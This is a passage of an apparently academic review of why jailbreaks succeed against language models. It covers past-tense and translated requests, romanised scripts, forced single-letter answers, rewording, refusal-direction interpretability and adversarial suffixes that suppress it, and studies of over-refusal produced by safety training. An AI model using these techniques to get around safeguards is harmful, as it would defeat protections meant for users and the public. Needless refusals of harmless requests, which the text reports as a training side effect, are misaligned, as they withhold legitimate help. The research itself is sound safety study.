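| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A single past-tense attempt worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time, so repeated tries account for only part of the increase. The success rate with repeated tries was 88%, or 65% under a stricter grader.

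Putting a request in the past tense can change its meaning as well as its grammar. "How do I graft an apple tree?" is a request for help with a task, while "How did people graft apple trees in the 1920s?" is a question about history, and most people would answer the two differently. The graders compared each reply with the original request, so a purely historical answer should usually have counted as a failed jailbreak. Still, a model that complies more readily when a question sounds historical may be misjudging the user's purpose rather than failing to recognise an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

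Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider whether the developers' training data contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or whether models treat questions about the past as more benign. To see whether more data could close the gap, they trained GPT-3.5 further on past-tense versions of half of their 100 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other half. When these refusals made up 5% of the new training data and ordinary conversations the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

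Adding the missing examples fixes the problem, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The rise in needless refusals suggests that the model did not learn that changing a request's tense leaves it just as harmful. It may have learned to refuse anything that resembled the new examples.

The weakness persisted in later models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 requests about crime and misconduct in West Africa, written in English and Hausa and in several tenses. The models replied safely to 40.0% of requests in the present tense, 15.6% in the past tense and 57.2% in the future tense. Many of the requests were evidently borderline, since the models answered most of them even in the present tense, and some concerned matters such as cheating in exams.

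In this study, the future tense made the models more cautious than the present tense did. If any change from the usual grammar of harmful requests weakened refusal, the future tense should have weakened it too. Either the newer models were trained on many harmful questions about the future, or they respond to what the tense implies about how the user will use the answer.

### Languages and scripts

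Translation keeps the meaning of a request while changing almost every token. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested 385 harmful requests in 18 languages on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides ordinary translation, they tried mixing two languages in a sentence, writing a translation in a different script, and translating the text back and forth.

Llama 3.1 complied with an average of about 8% of requests in ordinary translation across five widely used languages, including English and Chinese. Compliance exceeded 70% across languages with much less training text, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Even within one language, script affected compliance. The Aya model complied with 14% of the Korean requests in ordinary translation and 98% when the Korean was written in Latin letters. Changing the alphabet doesn't make a request more persuasive, so this result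 is strong evidence that refusal can fail without persuasion.

It is evidence for mismatched generalisation only if the models understood the requests. Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply as a success unless an automated grader classed it as a refusal, so a fluent but confused answer would count. They also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' hidden states. The classifiers did well in most languages but were close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The models may not have understood the requests in those two languages, in which case the failure was at least partly one of general ability, not just safety training.

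Results for the larger models in Said and Sani's study were more mixed. GPT-5.1 replied safely to 61.7% of present-tense requests in English but only 30.0% in Hausa. Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa, with 44.6% safe replies across all tenses compared with 37.1% in English. Said and Sani attribute this to the model refusing when it is uncertain. A gap in the training data therefore doesn't determine whether a model will refuse too little or too much. A model that has learned to be cautious with unfamiliar text will refuse more often outside its training examples.

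### Answer formats and small rewordings

Whether a model refuses depends on the form of the answer as well as the form of the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge. When the questions were given in open form, without the answer options, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they had refused the same questions in open form, and they chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the rest.

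To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues measured how likely Llama was to open its reply with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals. For questions that it usually refused when they were open-ended, showing the four answer options left this probability at around 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut it to about 0.05. Rewording the instruction or moving it between the developer's message and the user's made little difference.

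They then switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter. The probability that the model would begin with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off other heads in the same layers barely changed it. The effect was small and did not appear in Qwen, but it is what we would expect if objectives compete inside a model, with the parts that produce the requested letter suppressing the start of a refusal.

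A model told to answer with only a single letter has no permitted way to refuse, so some of the drop in refusals comes from following that instruction. A single letter is also less useful to a wrongdoer than an explanation. Even so, these models' refusals depended heavily on a formatting rule with no social content.

Smaller changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses, even when the meaning is the same. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examines 13 cases in which a model refused a prompt that endorsed a proposition but responded when the proposition was posed as a question. Adding an explicit endorsement after the question did not bring the refusal back. Copying a block of hidden states from the refused prompt into the endorsed question restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. The experimenters selected the cases because they showed this difference in refusal, so they do not show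 how common it is.

Rewording a harmful request does not consistently weaken refusal, which suggests that persuasive prompts don't work just because they are rewordings. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and four other forms (a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question). The rate of unsafe replies differed significantly from that for the original wording in six of the 20 comparisons. It fell in five and rose only for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%.

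The averages don't show that rewording changed the replies to many individual requests. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests that got a safe reply in their original form got an unsafe one in at least one other form. Sending the original wording five times to two of the models, with sampling randomness set to zero, produced no such changes. Rewording also turned answers into refusals for 6% to 18% of harmless requests.

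Since rewording did not raise compliance on average, it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between persuasive prompts and plain requests when each gets one try. But studies that count a request as broken if any of several rewrites succeeds will find an increase even if the rewrites contain no persuasion. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Zhou and colleagues found that 14.9% of requests got an unsafe reply in their original wording, and 27.8% did in at least one of the five forms. This is another reason to discount comparisons between one plain request and seven persuasive versions.

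### Learning a phrase instead of a judgement

If refusal depends so much on form, the examples that teach it may be part of the reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by changing the sample replies in safety training. A typical sample opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim made versions with only the apology, only the explanation, or both. They fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier training to refuse, on 256 of these samples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

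The fine-tuned models were tested on openly harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful because they contain alarming words, and four collections of jailbreak-style prompts. The table shows the share of each that the models answered.

| Model and training reply | Harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes | Jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, apology only | 3% | 48% | 25% |
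| Llama 3.1, apology and reasons | 2% | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, reasons only | 2% | 71% | 20% |
| Mistral, apology only | 5% | 56% | 27% |
| Mistral, apology and reasons | 1% | 49% | 16% |
| Mistral, reasons only | 4% | 75% | 15% |

The models trained with the apology refused many more harmless requests than those trained on reasons alone. For example, a Llama model trained on both the apology and the reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone explained it, but still refused to help blow up a house. Moving the apology from the start of the reply to the end raised the share of harmless lookalikes that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Explanations that named the particular request worked better than generic ones (80% against 66%).

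The wording of the apology was only part of the problem. Kim and Kim replaced it with a fixed, friendly greeting that didn't mention refusing, and Llama still answered only 44% of the lookalikes. The greeting appeared only in the safety samples, so the model could learn to produce it in response to alarming words, as it had with the apology. Using 15 different apologies raised the figure to 55%, still short of the 71% for reasons alone.

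They also trained models with the apology added only to the few dozen samples whose request contained one particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting photographs, down from 88%. All five models trained this way answered harmless questions containing the other words about as often as before, except questions about money, which they all answered less often.

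This is good evidence that models can learn when to say a phrase without learning to judge a request. It fits the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, because a stock apology is an easy opening to learn. Learning the phrase alone may also explain the needless refusals in the past-tense experiment, where every added example ended in the same short sentence.

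The study provides less evidence about jailbreaks than about needless refusals. Removing the apology while keeping the reasons changed compliance with jailbreak-style prompts by only about one percentage point. Including reasons reduced compliance by 4 to 5 points on Llama and 11 to 12 on Mistral, but jailbreak-style prompts still worked on 15% to 20% of attempts against the models trained on reasons alone. Learning a phrase is therefore only one cause of brittle refusal in these models. The models were also small and trained on only a few hundred safety examples, so a commercial model with far more training might depend less on any one phrase.

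### Social habits learned from human text

Meincke and colleagues also trace jailbreaks to training. They point to human writing that shows people deferring to others and keeping commitments, and to raters who reward agreeable replies. Someone who resists social pressure often seems less agreeable than someone who gives in, so the raters' feedback may strengthen a model's habit of giving in.

The part about feedback is nearly the same as competing objectives, because a reward for agreeable replies is a reward for helpfulness, which conflicts with training to refuse. The part about human text resembles the explanation of the past-tense result, because both are claims about which features of a prompt predicted the reply in the training data. The first claim is that a famous scientist's request works because answers usually follow such requests in human writing. The second is that a past-tense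 question works because refusals rarely followed such questions in safety training.

Pointing to training therefore cannot settle the dispute between persuasion and mechanics, because the disagreement is over what the model learned. It may have learned to respond to something social, such as the standing of the person asking, or to something superficial, such as the names and phrases that tend to appear near helpful answers. A social cue should keep working in a new wording, script or language that the model understands, while a superficial one should work only in familiar wording.

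*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments and varied who was asking and why. The models almost never refused when the user asked as a coach. Two of the four often refused when the user mentioned running a political campaign or admitted wanting to manipulate people. The claim being argued made much less difference, with average refusal rates between 19.3% and 30.3% across 80 claims. This pattern could come from weighing the speaker's role and intentions or from reacting to words like "coach" and "campaign", and it can be difficult to tell which. The replies to coaches usually labelled the fallacy, which suggests that the role affected how the models interpreted the user's needs as well as whether they helped.

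If social habits come mainly from human text, models from different developers should share them, because their pretraining data overlap heavily. The persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues support this, since compliance rose on models from three companies. Jordan's results with the door-in-the-face technique, which follows a large request with a smaller one, do not support it. In the original human experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly. The technique raised compliance by 14 to 37 points on four Anthropic models but lowered it on another, Claude Haiku 4.5, and on the leading OpenAI and Google models. The effect varied by developer and model family, and did not track capability. These differences more likely come from later training than from the text the models share.

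*RefusalBench* (2026) also found large differences between developers. It tested five models on 36 prompts about biological research in four neutral framings. Across the framings, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. The larger variation was mainly due to a framing that stressed safety restrictions. Refusal training evidently affects how much context can change a model's response.

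Models' refusals don't sound much like human ones, either. People usually soften a refusal with hedges, excuses or an explanation before the refusal itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models refused explicitly 90% of the time, never hedged, and opened with an explanation in only 3% of cases. Their style of refusal seems to come more from safety training than from human conversation. Models could still comply in human-like ways, but the difference in refusals makes it risky to assume that a model handles an objectionable request through one learned set of social rules.

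### The assistant as a simulated character

A related account treats the assistant as a character that the model simulates. Pretraining text comes from a great variety of speakers, and predicting it well requires picking up what sort of speaker is talking. On this account, safety training makes a helpful and cautious assistant the most likely speaker of the reply, and a prompt can make another speaker more likely. One can write the idea as

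$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{reply} \mid c, \text{prompt})$$

where $c$ ranges over possible characters. A jailbreak could work by changing which character replies, which alters the first factor. It could also leave the assistant in place and give that character a reason to answer, which alters the second. Only the second is much like persuading someone.

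The account fits several of the persuasion experiments. The student in the unity scene might well answer a sister's question without the usual assistant having been persuaded of anything. In the commitment prompts, the earlier answer shows that the speaker is someone who answers such questions, which could make the model's answers consistent even if it doesn't value consistency.

Training can also make a model avoid role-play. Claude 1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same formats. Wei and colleagues infer that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. If so, it had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format rather than the harmful content. It was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

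The weakness of the simulated-character account is that almost any change in behaviour can be described as a change of character. Testing it therefore requires a measurement other than compliance. For example, an experimenter could replace the harmful request with a question about the speaker's age, job or home, asked immediately after the cue. A model that has taken on the role of a student should answer as a student, while an assistant merely influenced by the cue should still describe itself as an AI. If the cue raises compliance without changing these answers, a change of character becomes a less likely explanation.

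### Separating social learning from surface habits

Comparing base models with tuned ones would show when the susceptibility arises. Base models seldom refuse, so compliance rates would be near their ceiling, and an experimenter would do better to measure how a cue changes the relative probability of an answer and a refusal. If $p$ is the probability of an answer rather than a refusal, and $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the contribution of tuning is

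$$(L_{\text{cue}} - L_{\text{control}})_{\text{tuned}} - (L_{\text{cue}} - L_{\text{control}})_{\text{base}}$$

If the cue has the same effect in both models, this difference is zero and the habit probably came from human text. A large positive difference would suggest that the habit came from feedback or from gaps in safety training. The comparison indicates when the model learned the habit, but not whether the habit is social, since a base model can learn superficial patterns too.

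Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study in which Góral and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with only wrong options. Base models were more likely to decline to answer, while tuned models tended to choose a wrong option anyway. In this setting, tuning made models go along with a bad request, as one would expect if feedback rewards cooperation. The result may not carry over to social cues, because the questions were not harmful and the pressure came from the format rather than from a person.

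Changing the training data would be more informative. Adding refusals of harmful past-tense requests removed the past-tense weakness, and a developer could likewise add refusals of harmful requests that cite an expert. Under either explanation, those prompts should then stop working. But if the model had learned something about social influence, it should also resist experts described in new ways, and perhaps appeals to family or popularity. If it had learned only wording, it should resist only phrases like those in the examples. The experimenter would also need to test harmless requests that mention experts, in case the model had started refusing those too.

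Researchers could also change the pretraining data to include fewer passages in which people defer to authority. This would be expensive with a large model, but small ones allow much tighter control. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained toy models on simple copying tasks, in balanced or unbalanced proportions, and then taught them to refuse one task. A similar experiment could use an artificial language in which only some speakers have authority, then test whether the model stops refusing because of a speaker's status or only because of the speaker's name.

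Experimenters could test existing models without retraining them by using cues that are socially strong but rare in text. They could invent an institution, explain in the prompt that everyone in a fictional society defers to it, and have one of its members make the request. A matched control would use the same name but describe an institution that nobody respects. A second pair of prompts could use a famous surname, which would belong to the well-known scientist in one prompt and to an unrelated person with no scientific standing in the other. A model that has learned about authority should respond to the invented institution's status but not to the surname alone, while a model that has learned surface associations should do the reverse.

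## The refusal direction and what it measures

Researchers who look for the cause of a jailbreak inside the model often start with the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations along which refused and answered requests differ. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard way of finding it. Many later studies treat a drop in the activations along this direction as a sign of a successful jailbreak.

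### How researchers compute it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded hidden states just before the reply, averaged them within each set and subtracted one average from the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, use the same definition, which one can write as

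$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being written in English, cancels in the subtraction. The refusal signal measures how strongly a single prompt activates the direction. To compute it, researchers divide $r$ by its length to get $\hat r$, then project the prompt's hidden state $h$ onto $\hat r$, which gives $h \cdot \hat r$.

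Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the harmful requests average (6, 3) and the harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.8, 0.6). A new request with hidden state (5, 4) has the projection

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4$$

This projection of 6.4 is close to the harmful average of 6.6 and far from the harmless average of 1.6. If added text moves the hidden state to (1, 2), the projection falls to 2.0, and the request looks much like a harmless one. If the text instead moves it to (2, 8), the hidden state moves slightly further, but the projection stays at 6.4 because the move is at right angles to the refusal direction.

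Some studies report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the hidden state. In the example, moving to (2, 8) lowers the cosine from 1.00 to 0.78 without changing the projection. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked decline in cosine similarity on jailbreak prompts. The decline probably reflects a weaker refusal signal, but growth of the hidden state in other directions would also lower the cosine.

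### What happens when researchers change it

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might not influence the reply, so Arditi and colleagues tested this by intervening on it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the part of the hidden states that lay along the direction, the models largely stopped refusing the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection. When they added the direction, the models refused even harmless requests. Refusal therefore depended on the direction, and adding the direction was enough to produce it.

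The interventions had little effect on most other abilities, but they lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, removed the direction from seven models and found that their scores fell by 3 to 8 points. Removing a direction they found by another method caused smaller losses in all seven. The standard direction therefore seems to include something besides refusal, although caution and truthfulness may be hard to separate on that test.

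Arditi and colleagues also studied one adversarial suffix in detail and found that it suppressed the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues later tested this finding on a much larger scale. For each of four small models, they produced 100 suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They measured each suffix's push, which is how much adding the suffix to a request lowered the request's projection onto the refusal direction.

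Ball and colleagues found that suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. When they analysed several properties together, the push was the best predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the strength of the signal on the bare request was a better predictor. Together, these properties explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

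They also tested whether a suffix works best on requests similar to the one it was optimised for. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model. An argument for answering one particular request should be less persuasive when attached to an unrelated one, so this is further evidence that suffixes don't work by giving reasons.

Most of these results are correlations. To test causation, Ball and colleagues changed the suffix search to favour a larger push away from the refusal direction. Average success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and fell below 1.4% when the search favoured the push too strongly. The push evidently contributes to success, but maximising it is not enough.

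### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues' results suggested that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by searching for other directions that also control it. A direction counted only if adding more of it made refusal more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

They found whole regions of such directions, shaped like cones. A cone consists of every combination

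$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. In two dimensions this is the wedge between two arrows. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, though the directions sampled from a cone worked less reliably as its dimension grew.

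Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers recombine what earlier layers produce. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They then looked for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these independent directions at once made the model comply more often, which is consistent with each direction contributing separately to refusal.

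Prompts can also suppress at least one of these directions. Suffixes optimised to do so succeeded 36% of the time. A jailbreak could therefore work through a direction that the standard method misses, but this result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks do. Wollschläger and colleagues add that they optimised all their directions on the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

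Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model may decline, including requests for help with a crime, questions too vague to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. On Gemma 2, most pairs of these directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

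Part of the similarity between two refusal directions with a cosine of 0.5 may come from the method. Most of the 11 directions start from the same average of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two directions is then 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5. Two kinds of refusal could therefore have directions this similar without sharing a mechanism.

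Joad and colleagues' interventions are better evidence of a shared mechanism. They built a test set on which each unmodified model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer, then added each of the 11 directions one at a time. On Gemma 2, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. They describe the directions as a single knob that controls how often the model refuses, while the choice of direction mainly affects how it words the refusal. For instance, the direction for questions about the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model isn't human.

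At those settings Gemma refused nearly everything, so differences between directions would be hard to detect. The pattern also had exceptions on Qwen, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left refusal rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

Removing the directions had less uniform effects. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts, from all categories, that each model stopped refusing.

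| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Range across all 11 single-category directions | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the different refusals share a common core but also have features specific to each kind. The success of the mixed direction supports the common core. The low figures for general safety refusals are harder to explain, because the paper also reports that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse. Whatever the explanation, a direction computed from one kind of request can be a poor measure of refusal in general.

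How closely Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction matches what safety training changed also varies by model. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares how training shifted a model's hidden states on safety-related prompts with how it shifted them on ordinary ones, so that changes common to both cancel. The main axis of the remaining change had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the refusal direction on Gemma 2, 0.77 on Llama 3.1, and 0.50 on Qwen2.5. A study that tracks only the refusal direction may therefore capture less of what safety training did on Qwen than on the other two.

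Kwon found that a single direction was also not enough once a reply had begun. Kwon forced a small Qwen model to open its replies agreeably, then tried to predict from its hidden states whether it would go on to refuse. The best single direction ranked a refused case above an answered one 73% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that used all the dimensions and 50% for guessing. Adding the single direction restored at most 7% of refusals, so it predicted the decision to some extent but didn't control it. These findings don't contradict the original result, because Kwon tested only 70 cases and used a later position than Arditi and colleagues did.

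### What else the direction carries

The harmful requests in Arditi and colleagues' comparison differ from the harmless ones in at least two ways, since their content is dangerous and the model refuses them. Subtracting the averages mixes these two differences, and the terminology reflects this. Ball and colleagues say that the refusal direction captures the model's representation of harmfulness, and Wollschläger and colleagues at one point call it the harmfulness direction, a name that other researchers reserve for a separate direction.

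*ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces the problem by using only harmful requests. It subtracts the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused, so much of the harmful content cancels out. The resulting direction is closer to a pure measure of refusal, but it may still include other differences between the two groups. For example, the model probably refuses the more blatant requests and answers the milder or more oddly phrased ones.

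The direction also affects the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested Gemma 2 on ten prompts about its own instructions. The model normally refused these by describing itself as a language model. With the harmful-minus-harmless direction added, it still refused the same prompts more than 80% of the time, but its refusals began to mention danger and illegality. Such words rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions of the same size.

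In a related test, they amplified features associated with harmful requests while asking the model 50 harmless questions. The model refused eight, including one about learning Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". A high refusal signal can therefore make the model write about harm when there is none, so such a reply is poor evidence of what the model detected in the request.

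A possible reason for the link with wording is that training teaches refusals through their wording. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, worked out what happens when a model learns the first token of a refusal. For a training example whose refusal opens with token $t$, the gradient at the final layer is

$$g_i = -w_t + W p_i$$

where $w_t$ is the vector the model uses to score that token, and $W p_i$ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the hidden state against the gradient, and so towards $w_t$. If every sample refusal opens with the same word, every harmful request gets a push in the same direction. If the openings vary, the pushes spread out.

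Labunets measures the spread with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. For the opening tokens, it equals one divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, when the openings were more varied, the model's hidden states had a higher stable rank and removing a single direction weakened refusal less.

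This suggests that the single refusal direction is partly a product of stock openings like "I'm sorry". It fits Kim and Kim's finding that models can learn when to apologise without learning to judge a request. If the same holds for larger models, a low refusal signal may partly mean that the model is less likely to open with a stock phrase. However, Labunets found only a partial match between the training updates and the refusal direction, and in only one small model.

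### Grammar or danger

A more radical criticism is that such a direction mostly tracks grammar. A researcher argued this on an online forum in 2026, using 20 matched sets of four sentences. Each set contained a command ("Write a tutorial on...") and a statement of fact about a harmful subject, and a command and a statement about a neutral one. The harmful and neutral commands differed by about one word. The researcher projected all 80 sentences onto a refusal direction in each of nine models, which had from 82 million to 8 billion parameters.

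The analysis used partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations. The average over the nine models was 0.638 for grammatical register (command or statement) and 0.083 for content (harmful or neutral). Register had a significant effect in all nine models, and content in five. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version projected higher than the harmful one.

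The forum study measured a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found. If theirs behaved the same way, studies that read it as a response to danger would be badly mistaken. The forum researcher took 15 pairs of phrases, each pairing a typical opening of a refusal with one of a compliant reply, averaged the hidden states over each phrase, and found the main axis of the differences. Arditi and colleagues started from users' requests, read the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted averages. They also showed that their direction controls refusal, whereas the forum researcher did not test what changing the direction would do.

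The design also favours grammar over subject. Turning a command into a statement changes the whole sentence, while changing the subject alters about one word, which may count for little in an average over many tokens. The statements also weren't requests, so the register factor combines grammar with whether the sentence asks for anything. A model would likely represent that difference strongly, regardless of how it represents danger.

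Grammar could still affect the standard direction. Suppose that commands add a fixed vector $g$ to the hidden state, and that commands make up a share $p_1$ of the harmful requests and $p_0$ of the harmless ones. The difference of averages then includes

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,g$$

If 90% of the harmful requests and 60% of the harmless ones are commands, then 0.3 of the grammar vector $g$ ends up in the refusal direction. If the shares are equal, the grammar vector cancels out. Even then, phrasing a prompt as a command would shift its projection by $g \cdot \hat r$, which is zero only if $g$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

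The forum study has some evidence on this last point. The researcher built a second direction from pairs of harmful and neutral commands with the same grammar. Projections onto it still depended far more on register (0.613) than on content (0.006). This construction is closer to the standard method, but it again used the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their average. A direct test would measure Arditi and colleagues' own direction on matched requests, such as a command and a question asking for the same thing, and then check whether adding the direction changes refusal equally for both.

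*Mood Matters* (2026) tested whether sentence form affects refusal itself. The model refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. It also mistakenly refused harmless prompts most often in these two forms, at 25% for commands and 30% for statements. Form therefore seems to contribute to refusal separately from content. The forum study had suggested that turning a command into a statement easily gets past refusal, but here the model refused the two about equally often.

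Amplifying one internal feature linked to sentence form made the model refuse every time, whatever the form, compared with about 18% of the time for steering in general. But suppressing the feature produced harmful compliance in only 8% of cases. *Mood Matters* concludes that a signal for harmful meaning can sustain refusal even without the grammatical signal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal is mostly about grammar.

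### What a weak refusal signal can show

Different jailbreaks affect the refusal signal differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1. Role-play prompts and requests disguised as computer code lowered the signal just before the reply. Readable prompts reworded by another model succeeded while the signal was still active. For the role-play and reworded prompts, the signal was also strong while the model wrote the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that this was too late to stop the model from continuing.

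So a jailbreak can succeed while the refusal signal stays strong. These readings come from a late layer, and the signal that determines the reply might be in an earlier layer or along one of the other refusal directions. Finding the standard signal unchanged therefore does not show that the refusal mechanism was unaffected.

A weak refusal signal is also easy to overinterpret. In the earlier example of a user who asks how to kill a child process, the signal should fall once the user mentions the Linux server, because the model then has a good reason to answer. An adversarial suffix added to a dangerous request can produce the same fall without giving the model a reason to answer. In the two-dimensional example, both additions might move the hidden state from (5, 4) to (1, 2), and a researcher couldn't tell from the new projection of 2.0 which one the user had written.

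Restoring the signal also doesn't show whether the jailbreak persuaded the model or caused a mechanical failure. If a researcher raises the projection back to 6.4 and the model refuses again, the fall was a necessary step in the jailbreak. But the model would probably also refuse the Linux question if its projection were raised, since adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests. Either persuasion or a mechanical failure could have caused the fall.

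The refusal direction is more useful with a matched control. Meincke and colleagues tested commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read, but their pairs of prompts could also be run on an open model. If a request from a sister lowered the refusal signal more than the same request from a stranger or an ordinary acquaintance, that would show that a response to kinship, or to something closely tied to it, affects the refusal mechanism. This would support the weak form of the social explanation.

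The strong form also requires that the model assess the request differently. The refusal signal comes after any such assessment, close to the reply, so it may fall because the model's assessment changed or because the model failed to act on its assessment. Distinguishing between these requires a second measurement, separate from refusal, of how harmful the model judges the request to be.

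## Whether a jailbroken model still registers harm

If researchers measure a model's recognition of harm separately from its refusal, they can test whether a successful jailbreak changes how the model interprets the request or only how it responds.

Early evidence suggested that jailbreaks reduce the harm a model registers in a request. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a mechanism that different kinds of jailbreak might share. They extracted a direction associated with one class of jailbreak and used it to make other classes less effective, which hints at a common cause. They suggested that jailbreaks might work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Jailbreaks lowered their measure of perceived harm, but the size of the drop had no clear link to success, and the evidence was only correlational. The 2026 version of the paper still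 concludes that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce perceived harm.

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky measured harm at the chat template tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction. When they used all the tokens of the prompt instead, the drops in measured harm were smaller.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, began by observing that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when they removed the template tokens that follow the user's message. The model already has the whole request by the last token of the message, so it apparently does something further at the template tokens that leads to refusal.

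Zhao and colleagues therefore compared hidden states at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so typical requests can't show whether a position represents harmfulness or refusal. For each position, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the exceptions resembled, namely harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. None of the requests included a jailbreak.

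| Exception | At the end of the instruction, it resembles | At the end of the template, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The hidden state thus corresponds to the content of the request at the end of the instruction, and to the model's behaviour at the end of the template. Of the positions tested, only the last token of the instruction showed the pattern for harm.

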